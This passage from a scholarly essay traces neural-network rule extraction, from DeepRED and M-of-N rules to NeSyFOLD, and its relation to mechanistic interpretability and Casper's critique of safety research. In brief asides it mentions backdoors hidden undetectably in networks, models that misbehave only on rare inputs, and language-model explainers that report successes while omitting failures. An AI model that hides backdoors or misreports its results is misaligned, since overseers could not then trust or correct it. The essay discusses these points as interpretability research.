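Merging can greatly increase the number of rules. For example, a network might have three hidden layers, with two conditions in every rule and three rules needed to describe each condition. One rule about the last hidden layer then becomes 3² = 9 rules about the layer before, each with four conditions. Those become 9 × 3⁴ = 729 rules about the first hidden layer, each with eight conditions, and then 729 × 3⁸, or nearly 4.8 million, rules about the inputs. As it merges, DeepRED deletes redundant conditions and impossible rules, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. This helps a great deal, but the number of rules still grows exponentially in the worst case.

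Zilke and colleagues tried DeepRED on five networks, the largest of which was trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from other digits. Of 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 of them because they exceeded a 10-gigabyte memory limit. Only 4 of the 21 runs on handwritten digits finished, and only because the researchers had first removed inputs the network didn't need. The five networks had just 15 to 70 hidden units each, so DeepRED was already failing on networks far smaller than modern ones.

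The most interesting test was a parity problem, in which the network must detect whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. A decision tree learned only from the network's outputs did no better than guessing on new cases. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that were correct for all the rest. This worked because the network computed parity in stages, combining a few inputs at a time, so the examples only had to cover the combinations needed at each stage. The result is good evidence that reading a network's internals can reveal something its outputs don't, although the researchers had built this network by hand instead of training it. The extracted rules were also unreadable, with 128 rules of eight conditions each for a function that takes one sentence to describe. No shorter set of rules of this kind would have been correct.

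On the two artificial problems, DeepRED beat the simple tree when the underlying function was hard to express as a tree, but did clearly worse when it was easy. More training data sometimes made its rules worse, and Zilke and colleagues couldn't explain why. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, from the same group, then retrained deep networks to make rules easier to extract, much as Craven and Shavlik had done with shallow networks.

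### ECLAIRE and NN2Rules

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids the explosion. It learns rules that predict the network's answer from each hidden layer separately. It then treats all the conditions in a rule as a single yes-or-no question and learns rules that answer it from the inputs. DeepRED replaces conditions one by one and has to multiply the results. ECLAIRE only has to add them, because it replaces a whole rule at once. With the tree-learning program used in the paper, running time grows at worst in proportion to the number of layers and the cube of the number of examples.

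Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on tasks from breast cancer prognosis to particle detection. They report that it produced more accurate and shorter rule sets than DeepRED and its successor REM-D, with orders of magnitude less computation. ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to guide its search for rules, but it doesn't model how each layer depends on the one before it. The finished rules map inputs directly to answers and don't trace the computation through the network.

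*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules that give the same answer as the network on every possible input, which makes them both sound and complete. A ReLU unit is linear wherever it is active and zero everywhere else, so a list of rules can record which formula applies to which inputs. Lal and Mithal illustrate the method with a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). For a big red tomato, both hidden units output 1 and the output unit's sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the tomato counts as ripe. For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both hidden units output 0 and the sum is −1. The network therefore reduces to the rule "ripe if red and not small".

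NN2Rules needs categorical inputs, so it has to divide numeric inputs into ranges first. For each unit, it also has to combine the rules of all the units that feed into it. If p units feed into it and each has n rules, there can be nᵖ combinations. Lal and Mithal reduce the work by making every rule mention the inputs in the same order, but an exact list of rules can still be very long. Wurm's hardness result makes it unlikely that any exact method avoids this in general.

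### Which layers can rules describe?

By this time many researchers thought that rules couldn't describe the hidden units of a large network, because such networks use distributed representations. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested this in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. They returned to M-of-N rules, which they thought the field had "forgotten", and measured how accurately rules of a given complexity could describe each layer.

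Odense and d'Avila Garcez used convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small filters across an image to detect the same patterns at every position. So that a rule could describe a unit, they chose a threshold for its activation and counted the unit as on when its activation exceeded the threshold. They picked the threshold that was most informative about the network's final output, then chose thresholds for the unit's inputs in a similar way. For each filter, they studied only the most informative position.

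Odense and d'Avila Garcez then sorted the inputs by the size of their weights and tried every M-of-N rule made from the first input, the first two, the first three, and so on. For n inputs, this means testing about n² rules instead of exponentially many. Alexander and Mozer had used the same ordering in the 1990s, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't cite them, so even researchers trying to revive M-of-N rules could miss earlier work on them.

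The best rule R is the one with the lowest value of

L(R) = E(R) + βC(R),

where E is the share of test cases on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. To measure complexity, they write the M-of-N rule out as ordinary rules and count the conditions. "3 of 4" becomes four rules with three conditions each, or 12 conditions, while "5 of 13" becomes 1,287 rules with 6,435 conditions. They take the logarithm and scale it so that a single condition scores 0 and the most complex possible rule scores 1. For a filter that looks at 25 pixels, "3 of 4" scores about 0.14 and "5 of 13" about 0.49. Raising β from zero and repeating the search gives a curve of error against complexity for each layer.

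The main experiment used three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 units, and an output layer. Two were identical except that the convolutional layers used ReLU activations in one and tanh in the other. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. The third network was an autoencoder, whose first three layers learned to reconstruct the images before the output layer learned to classify them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied each layer's rules to the network's true activations from the previous layer, so errors couldn't build up from layer to layer as they would in a complete chain of rules.

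The results varied a great deal by layer:

- **The convolutional layers** had no rules that were both simple and accurate enough. Tanh units allowed much simpler rules than ReLU units for the same error, perhaps because fewer inputs make a small difference to a unit that levels off.
- **The third layer** was the hardest to describe in the ReLU and tanh networks. Many inputs seemed too weak to earn a place in a rule, but together they had a large effect. The autoencoder's third layer was easier.
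- **The output layer** of the ReLU and tanh networks had short, accurate rules, often with as few as three of the 128 units. For the autoencoder's output layer, no rule of any complexity was accurate, although the paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the successes.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then extracted rules from the output layers of networks trained on two other sets of images, the Olivetti faces and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. Agreement with the network barely fell when they penalised complexity:

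| Images | Complexity, no penalty | Agreement, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Agreement, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the baselines are high. With ten digits, the output unit for any one digit should be off about 90% of the time, so a rule that always predicts "off" would score about 90%. With 40 faces it would score about 97.5%. The rules beat both baselines, the one for digits by a wide margin. But when Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave the rules 1,000 images altered to fool the digit network, the most complex rules classified 376 correctly and the network none. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks. It also means that rules that match a network on ordinary images can differ from it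 on unusual ones, where someone checking for safety would most want to know what the network does.

The failure in the hidden layers is harder to interpret. Odense's doctoral thesis, *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (2019), distinguishes three sources of error. Compression error comes from reducing a continuous activation to on or off. Complexity error comes from insisting on simple rules. Structural error comes from an imperfect search or from the form of the rules. For example, no single M-of-N rule can express the behavior of a unit with weights 2, 0.6 and 0.6 and a bias of −1, which is on if x₁ is true or if x₂ and x₃ both are. Odense argues that only complexity error is a property of the network itself.

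By that classification, the experiment doesn't show that the hidden layers are too complicated for rules. The error in these layers stayed high even when the search did not penalize complexity, so much of it must have come from the on-off thresholds or the restriction to M-of-N rules. The search was probably not the main problem, at least in small networks. Its rules there were at most about three percentage points less accurate than rules of similar complexity from CORELS, a slower program that finds provably optimal rules. Odense expected that giving each unit more than two values would make the rules more accurate but also more complex. He and d'Avila Garcez concluded only "tentatively" that distributed representations make rule extraction from hidden layers impractical.

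The paper went online in March 2020, the same month as the first article in the Circuits series, which set out to reverse-engineer image classifiers unit by unit and became a founding text of mechanistic interpretability. Both projects studied the same kind of network and used pictures to show what its units respond to. Odense's thesis combines rules for the output layer with pictures for the hidden units in those rules, so that a rule for recognising a particular face comes with an image for each condition. The Circuits researchers used pictures to interpret units, then read the weights between them directly, and didn't require a short rule to predict when each unit would be on.

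### Logic programs from image classifiers

More recent neurosymbolic systems mostly follow the division that Odense and d'Avila Garcez found, and use rules only for the last step. NeSyFOLD does this for convolutional networks. It measures how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each training image, then applies a threshold for each filter to produce a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each image and a column for each filter. A rule-learning algorithm learns a logic program that predicts the class from this table. The rules can have exceptions. For example, a rule might classify a room as a bathroom if filter 12 is on, unless filter 40 is on too. To make the program readable, NeSyFOLD names the filters by comparing the regions they respond to with labelled parts of the images, so "filter 12" might become "sink".

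The program can replace the layers after the filters, but it doesn't describe how the network recognises a sink. Accurate names also depend on the filters being specific, since a filter that responds to both sinks and windows has no single correct name. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes the related point that when DeepRED and ECLAIRE are applied to images, the rules have to start from features in the network's intermediate layers, because rules about individual pixels would be useless to a reader.

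NeSyViT extends the approach to vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models. Vision transformers have no filters to serve as ready-made detectors, so NeSyViT adds a layer modelled on sparse autoencoders and trains it so that only a few units are active for any image. The logic program uses those units as its conditions. Sparse autoencoders are a tool from mechanistic interpretability, so some influence now runs from the newer field to the older one. As with KBANN, however, the rules describe a network that has been altered to suit them.

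Work on the older problem continues alongside these systems. Wurm's 2025 paper on checking rules cites DeepRED. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which applies rules to language models, cites both El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review and recent research on circuits. Sawant and Krejčí's review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), covers both fields and ends with neurosymbolic systems such as NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT. Its history, headed "From Rule based Interpretable ML to Mechanistic Interpretability", begins with heatmaps and other explanations of single predictions and leaves out the rule extraction of the 1990s.

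## The view that safety researchers overlooked earlier work and repeated it

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. In one post he argued that AI safety researchers ignored other people's work on interpretability and redid some of it under new names. He still thought mechanistic interpretability was one of only two approaches that might expose a model that passes every test and then misbehaves on some rare input.

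He was criticizing a community more than a method. The community consisted of a few research groups linked by personal ties and an online forum. He had recently co-written *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the inside of a network. By his count, only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on work by safety researchers. He had often heard people in the community advise newcomers to spend little time on the literature and start a project instead. Some of them also spoke a little dismissively of "traditional interpretability". This is one person's account of conversations, but he was well placed to hear them.

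### Explaining a network by writing a program

In his main argument, Casper divides mechanistic interpretability into two steps. Researchers first come up with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs, perhaps as pseudocode or a graph. They then test how well the hypothesis matches the network's internal computation.

He thought the second step was manageable. A technique called causal scrubbing, for example, swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter, and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. The first step is the hard one, because finding the hypothesis means writing a program. In an interview with Daniel Filan, who had worked with him when he was an intern at Berkeley, Casper distinguished three versions of the problem by what the researcher starts from:

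- Program synthesis starts from a description of the task.
- Program induction starts from examples of inputs and outputs.
- Programming language translation starts from the internals of the network, which is treated as a program in an unreadable language.

Rule extraction already had versions of the last two. TREPAN learns a decision tree from the network's outputs, which is close to induction, and MofN turns weights into rules, which is close to translation. The choice matters when a network solves a problem in an unexpected way. A synthesis program given only the task "add two numbers on a clock", or a table of correct sums, would probably return ordinary addition with a wrap-around. The network that learned to do this with a Fourier transform gives the same answers, so only examining its internals could reveal the difference.

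All three problems are old and hard, and have their own textbooks. Even translating between Python and Java is only partly automatic and relies on many hand-written rules, although people can read both languages. Casper expected translation from a network's weights to be harder. He thought that safety researchers had avoided this difficulty by studying tasks so simple that a person could guess the program. He argued that solving toy problems by hand would help with real networks about as much as writing small programs by hand helps with automatic program synthesis. In his view, computers would have to generate the hypotheses if mechanistic interpretability was to be useful in practice.

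He wrote that other researchers had already begun. He pointed to work by Zhang and colleagues on extracting decision trees from networks, by Verma, Trivedi and their colleagues on distilling networks into programs, and by Ren and colleagues on turning a network into a graph of symbolic concepts. He thought some of this research had gone further toward the safety community's goals than the community itself had.

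However, part of the work Casper recommended had a different goal from his own. Distilling a network into a program usually means fitting the program to the network's answers, so the result is only a surrogate. It can't reliably show whether a model is hiding something, because the hidden behaviour may never have appeared among those answers.

He also conceded that neurosymbolic methods had not yet scaled up or proved useful for many practical problems, and took this as a sign of trouble ahead. This concession weakens the charge of neglect, because safety researchers who had read this literature in 2023 would have learned that their problem was hard but wouldn't have found a method that worked on a large language model.

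### How far the comparison holds

One of several people who replied to Casper in the comments under his post agreed that mechanistic interpretability might turn out to need program synthesis, but thought this was far from obvious and that "reinventing" was much too strong a word. The commenter also pointed out that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper accepted this in general but replied that work on toy problems should at some point lead to competitive engineering, and that he had seen no clear trend towards this in about six years of research on circuits.

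Another commenter asked why Casper hadn't mentioned reverse engineering, which means recovering a readable program from compiled machine code. Researchers in the field had been discussing that analogy for some time, and one had consulted an expert on it. Casper replied that these discussions came close to his point but "don't act on it", because they offered an analogy but no methods.

Filan objected on more technical grounds that someone studying a trained network has every weight, and so has much more to go on than someone writing a program from a specification. *Toward Transparent AI* cites him for describing the goal as turning networks into readable pseudocode, but he suggested that a full translation may be unnecessary. Programmers use type checkers to confirm a few facts about a program, such as that it never tries to add a number to a word, without explaining the rest. Casper liked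 this idea. He agreed that having the task, the examples and the weights together helps in practice, though he knew of no proof that it makes the problem easier in theory.

The two also discussed Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding whether a program has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. The theorem doesn't directly apply to an ordinary feedforward network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. Wurm's result on checking rules is a better guide to how hard the problem is. Filan mentioned a similar result, that someone can hide a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it amounts to solving a hard problem about graphs, even with full access to the weights.

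Filan concluded that researchers might need networks with a helpful structure, and could use toy problems to learn which structures help. Casper had already reached a similar conclusion. He was surprised that safety researchers put so little effort into training networks to be readable, and suggested combining several known techniques to do it. Craven and Shavlik had taken this approach earlier in rule extraction, training networks so that their weights would form clusters, but neither Filan nor Casper mentioned their work.

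### Entanglement and superposition

Casper's second example concerns vocabulary. In 2012 Bengio and colleagues described how networks "entangle" representations, so that no single neuron stands for a single concept. Research on disentangling them grew large enough to have its own survey by 2022. Safety researchers meanwhile studied "polysemantic" neurons and "superposition". According to Casper, the 2020 article that introduced the circuits programme mentioned the earlier literature once and cited nothing from it, although "entanglement" was then a much more common term. He acknowledged that a 2022 paper from the same line of research discussed that literature more thoroughly.

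The terminology wasn't entirely new either. Casper found "polysemous" and "superposition" in a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. He also found a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how a code can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

Entanglement and superposition overlap but differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The feature "cat" raises both equally, while "car" raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, so the layer is entangled. The two feature directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. With three features in the same plane, as in superposition, no rotation can do this, because there are only two axes.

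Superposition is the second case. *Toward Transparent AI* describes the aim of disentanglement as something closer to a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts, which superposition makes impossible without adding neurons. In the interview, Casper defined entanglement broadly, as any departure from a one-to-one match, whether or not superposition is the cause. By that definition, the safety researchers were studying a special case of an older problem under a new name. But they were also asking what happens when features outnumber dimensions, a question the old name left open.

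One commenter asked Casper whether an older paper on entanglement had made the same points as the later work on superposition, with similar experiments. Casper didn't name one in his reply. He said missing citations were a lesser problem than a line of research that caused "confusion and redundant work". The commenter had also distinguished between groups that use different words but keep in touch, which is normal in science, and a group that uses different words because it is isolated and wastes effort as a result. The commenter thought Casper's evidence was consistent with either case.

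Casper's best evidence of wasted effort is the softmax linear unit, an activation function that safety researchers introduced in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret. It makes the neurons in a layer compete to be active, a mechanism called lateral inhibition. AlexNet had used a form of lateral inhibition in 2012, and *Toward Transparent AI* lists three papers from 2018 and 2019 that use it to separate features. Filan objected that the 2022 paper mentions lateral inhibition by name, so its authors had hardly reinvented it. Casper agreed that they probably knew the background, but he worried that their readers would hear a lot about this one technique and little about the alternatives.

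The disentanglement literature contained at least one result worth knowing. *Toward Transparent AI* cites a proof by Locatello and colleagues that no method can reliably disentangle features from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. The data may look the same whether the "true" features are the ones a researcher has in mind or some mixture of them. Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active at once, so the proof doesn't rule them out, but it implies that the features they find depend on that assumption. Barez and colleagues now list unstable features among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Training one again from a different random start can produce different features. Researchers who had read the older work would have had reason to look for this problem early.

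Casper had smaller complaints of the same kind. One was about the name of "contrast-consistent search", a method for detecting when a model believes a statement is false. He thought calling it "contrastive probing" would have connected it to existing work on probes.

Some readers defended new names and even reinvention. One argued that people don't see every consequence of what they know, so putting an old idea in new terms can help them notice something they had missed, and that working out a result again teaches skills that reading it doesn't. Casper accepted that this happens. He said in the interview that computer scientists probably learned more from having both Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two equivalent ways of defining computation. But he saw no sign of such a benefit with superposition.

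### How far back Casper looked

Casper's argument is often relevant to rule extraction, but he doesn't discuss the rule extraction of the 1990s. His post recommends papers on trees, programs and symbolic graphs from 2018 to 2021, and includes no work by Towell, Craven or Thrun. *Toward Transparent AI* cites more than 300 works, but not Andrews and colleagues' taxonomy or anything by Craven, Thrun or Giles. He did cite Thorpe's 1989 paper on distributed codes, so he didn't limit himself to recent work in general.

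So Casper shows that safety researchers paid little attention to their contemporaries. His argument applies to rule extraction only if a community that overlooked papers from 2019 would also have overlooked papers from 1993. This is plausible, but Casper himself didn't cite the first wave, even though he knew the literature well and was looking for earlier attempts to turn networks into programs. Odense and d'Avila Garcez, who work in the neurosymbolic tradition, likewise missed Alexander and Mozer's search for M-of-N rules. If people outside the safety community had also forgotten these papers, the habits of safety researchers can't be the whole explanation.

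Filan asked Casper which outside work the safety community undervalued. Casper said he didn't have a very good answer, but he chose research on automatically generating inputs that expose a network's flaws. He praised the Madry Lab at MIT, whose members probably didn't think of themselves as interpretability researchers. He didn't mention program synthesis or decision trees. He later co-wrote the 2025 review by Sharkey and many others, which also leaves rule extraction out of its three threads of interpretability research.

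A missing citation does not always mean that researchers overlooked earlier work. In the discussion under his post, a commenter suggested that causal scrubbing had duplicated work by Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model captures the cause-and-effect structure of a complicated one. A developer of causal scrubbing replied that the team had known that work well and thought its own approach was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

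### Did the generation of hypotheses become automatic?

Casper told Filan that automation would probably become central to the most relevant kinds of interpretability, and invited people to hold him accountable. Three years later, his prediction looks mostly right. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of the field's six main orientations, and describe a standard pipeline whose later stages follow work from 2023. A sparse autoencoder first extracts features from a model. A language model is then given texts that strongly activate a feature and generates an explanation, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another language model uses the explanation to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. If the predictions correlate well with the real activations, the explanation passes.

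By 2026 researchers had built agents that also revise their hypotheses:

- The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) explains the parts of a circuit one at a time. In each round it studies the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, which can include interventions on the model. It stops when it settles on a final hypothesis.
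- *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests each explanation of a feature on 24 cases by default, some of them designed to break it, and uses criticism from a language model to refine it. The target is 80% accuracy.
- *Mechanist* (2026) presents a system that starts from nothing but a topic. It forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 interpretability methods, checks the evidence and revises its ideas.

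These systems do the job that Casper thought needed automating, but they generate hypotheses with general-purpose language models (Anthropic's Claude in the first and third cases) instead of the program synthesis algorithms in the literature he recommended. In 2023 he noted that language models had had limited success at translating between programming languages, and suggested that the field might need symbolic methods. He also told Filan that coding models and chatbots were making more automation possible, so he partly foresaw this. Still, the field automated hypothesis generation without first catching up on decision trees and program induction, which counts against the idea that skipping this literature held it back.

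The explanations also differ from extracted rules in form. A computer can run an M-of-N rule on any input and check the answer. An explanation such as "Python code that reads or writes files" has no exact meaning, so the standard pipeline needs a second language model to turn it into predictions, and that model can make mistakes.

Casper's division of the work into a hard step and an easier one fits current work less well, because hypotheses are now easy to generate and much of the difficulty has moved to checking them. If the 24 test cases were independent, an explanation that is right only 70% of the time would still reach the 80% target about once in nine tries, and a system that keeps refining its explanations gets several tries. Across a million features, a great many bad explanations would pass. Barez and colleagues warn that one explainer can repeat the same error across every feature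 it labels, and that language models may report their successes and leave out their failures. They want people to review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, and they count an automated hypothesis as weak evidence until it has passed a human or causal check.

*Toward Transparent AI* had recommended much the same division of labour in 2022, with people screening interpretations instead of producing them. It also criticised interpretability researchers for too often mistaking hypotheses for conclusions. On this point, the survey's forecast was more accurate than the blog post's.

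### What neglect would predict

If mechanistic interpretability papers seldom cite rule extraction because researchers overlooked it, the old papers should contain results that those researchers later had to work out for themselves. Beyond sharing a goal, the old results would have to match the new ones closely, as in the test the commenter put to Casper about superposition, and hold for networks like the ones safety researchers study.

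The claim of neglect also implies that the old methods are still useful. If so, researchers who apply them to language models should learn things that circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders don't reveal, or learn the same things with less effort. If the methods fail on these models, safety researchers lost little, even if they never read the papers.

Finally, if this view is right, safety researchers should have cited rule extraction less often than people who analysed neural networks in other fields, which had no tradition of telling newcomers to skip the literature. If the other fields ignored it just as much, the cause must be something the two groups share, such as the kind of network they study or the age of the papers.

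## The view that rule extraction asked a different question

Another explanation for rule extraction's small influence is that it gave researchers in mechanistic interpretability little to borrow. On this view, most rule extraction summarised what a network decides, while mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how it decides. Some of the older methods described a network's internal workings, but they relied on assumptions that suited the small networks of the 1990s and fail for language models.

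Sawant and Krejčí make the first of these claims in their July 2026 review. They write that extracted rules often approximate a network's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another. They add that the network may reach its answers in some other way, and they call the two approaches "complementary rather than interchangeable".

### What counts as a mechanism

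Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the distinction more exact. They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- It is model-level, so it explains the network itself and not a larger system built around it, such as a chatbot with search tools.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network.
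- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the steps from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable.

They also define such an explanation as faithful to the extent that, at every layer i, the intermediate values sᵢ it implies closely match the network's actual activations xᵢ over the inputs of interest. Matching only the final answers, which rule extraction researchers call fidelity, isn't enough.

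"Exclusive or" is a simple example. The answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. Here are two hand-built networks that compute it, each with two hidden units that are on when their sum is above zero:

- In network 1, the hidden units compute a + b − 0.5 (on if either input is true) and a + b − 1.5 (on if both are). The output is on if the first hidden unit is on and the second is off.
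- In network 2, the hidden units compute a − b − 0.5 (on if only a is true) and b − a − 0.5 (on if only b is). The output is on if either hidden unit is on.

| a | b | Hidden units of network 1 | Hidden units of network 2 | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | off, off | off, off | no |
| false | true | on, off | off, on | yes |
| true | false | on, off | on, off | yes |
| true | true | on, on | off, off | no |

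A decision tree fitted to the outputs would be the same for both networks and have 100% fidelity, but it couldn't show which algorithm each network uses. The difference between the algorithms matters when someone changes the network. With the second hidden unit switched off, network 1 wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are true, while network 2 wrongly outputs no when only b is true.

It can also matter when the inputs change. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this, but researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake. A surrogate fitted to ordinary photographs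 would probably have missed it, because few of those photographs would have misleading labels.

### Rules that describe the inside

The main objection is that this distinction separates mechanistic interpretability from pedagogical methods such as TREPAN, but not from decompositional ones. SUBSET, for example, reads the weights and writes rules for every unit. For network 1, it would find that one hidden unit is on if a or b is true, that the other is on if both a and b are true, and that the output is on if the first unit is on and the second is off. It would find different rules for network 2, and in both cases the rules would be exactly the algorithm the network uses. The rules predict every hidden activation, so they pass Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test. They also meet all four conditions for a mechanistic explanation.

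MofN and DeepRED were meant to produce the same kind of description for larger networks, though less exactly. Barez and colleagues likewise present the finite automata that Giles and Omlin extracted from recurrent networks as an alternative to circuits for modelling an internal mechanism. A more recent method, from *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), uses a surrogate only to suggest rules, then ties them to particular neurons and tests them by intervening on those neurons.

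Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use surrogates. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes swapping parts of a language model for more readable components trained to imitate them, then tracing the steps of the computation through the resulting "replacement model". This model gives the same output as the original in only about half of cases.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and treats every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used to answer chosen questions about the network. On this account, a tree from TREPAN only has to predict the network's output for a given input, while a circuit must also predict what would happen if someone switched off one of its parts. Classifying explanations by the questions they have to answer seems better than classifying them by field, since each field has produced both kinds.

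### Is there one algorithm to find?

The distinction also assumes that a network has a particular algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network contains a single idealised explanation of its behaviour, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found that current tests can't always identify a single explanation.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. Each of these could be read as logic gates in an average of about 536 ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions just as the algorithm's steps would. Both algorithms had placements that matched perfectly, 159 in total.

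When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. The researchers acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think someone would have to show why.

A similar problem came up with modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms for it. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. To add 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour clock, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 300° and 90°, and gets 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of all pairs that sum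 to 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. Pizza fails for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The networks reduced these errors by using several circles at once.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that some networks used Clock and others Pizza. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined two of those networks, one labelled Clock and one labelled Pizza, and found that the neurons in both encoded the midpoints that Pizza needs. They concluded that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. The two algorithms are certainly different, but whether trained networks use both is now doubtful.

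Zhong and colleagues had also left one layer unexplained. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they treated it as a black box and checked its outputs for every possible input, much as a pedagogical method would.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that mechanistic interpretability still has "no precise notion of a valid interpretation". They suggest that researchers could instead test whether two networks share an interpretation without first saying what it is. The difference in aims is therefore less sharp than Sawant and Krejčí suggest. Activations and interventions rule out many explanations that the network's answers alone would allow, but they may still leave more than one.

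So a difference in aims can explain why nobody borrowed TREPAN, but not why nobody borrowed MofN. The explanation for MofN has to rest on what the decompositional methods assumed about networks. Towell and Shavlik stated their assumptions that units are nearly on or off and that their meanings are stable. They also assumed, without saying so, that the inputs already have names.

### Units that are nearly on or off

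Towell and Shavlik didn't consider the first assumption "particularly restrictive". The logistic function levels off at 0 and 1, so making it a little steeper pushes most units towards one end or the other. A ReLU unit can be off, but it has no maximum, so "on" covers every positive number. The residual stream, which carries information through a transformer, has no natural off state. It is a list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds its output to those numbers.

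Modular addition shows how much information a threshold can remove. The networks store each of the 59 numbers as a point on a circle, using two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. A rule based only on whether each coordinate is above zero could identify the quarter of the circle a number is in, but not which of the 15 or so numbers in that quarter it is. The algorithm needs the number's exact position to do the addition.

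Systems that extract rules from image classifiers still need this assumption, and they make it hold by changing the network. Sawant and Krejčí describe how NeSyViT trains its added layer with a penalty that pushes activations towards 0 or 1. Users of NeSyFOLD can retrain the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class, which often shortens the rules by more than 60% without reducing the classifier's accuracy. This is reasonable for someone who wants a readable classifier, but it is less useful to a safety researcher, who usually wants to understand an existing model, because retraining may change what they want to study.

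### Units with stable meanings

KBANN's hidden units had names because they came from an expert's rules. Hidden units in networks that start from random weights have no such names, which Towell and Shavlik say is why Saito and Nakano's program skipped them.

Superposition would make the problem worse. Take the three features from the earlier example, represented by three arrows in a plane, and let the plane's two axes be two units. Feature A adds (0, 1) to the units' activations, B adds (−0.87, −0.5) and C adds (0.87, −0.5). If a unit counts as on when its activation is above zero, two rules describe the units exactly:

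- Unit 1 is on if C is present and B is absent.
- Unit 2 is on if A is present, unless B and C are both present too.

Neither unit stands for a single feature, and no combination of on and off shows that B is present. The next layer can still detect B from the exact activations, as long as few features are active at once. Rules for that layer written in terms of "unit 1 is on" and "unit 2 is on" would therefore leave out information the network uses. Different thresholds would help in some cases, but two on-off units have only four combinations, which is too few to distinguish all eight combinations of three features.

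Rule extraction researchers knew that distributed representations were a problem. Thrun wrote in 1994 that in networks with such representations "individual hidden units typically do not represent clear, logical entities". He observed that writing rules for each unit worked best when units had few connections and were either on or off.

In his own solution, validity interval analysis, Thrun gave up on rules for hidden units. He stopped trying to describe each unit in the networks that most resembled modern ones, which is good evidence that the two fields had different questions. He did hope that his method would suit deep networks, since errors can build up from layer to layer when rules are only approximate.

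### Inputs that already have names

Each of the 228 inputs to the promoter network had a definite meaning, such as "there is a T at position −36", so a biologist could read a rule about these inputs without knowing anything about the network. TREPAN's inputs, such as votes in Congress, were just as clear.

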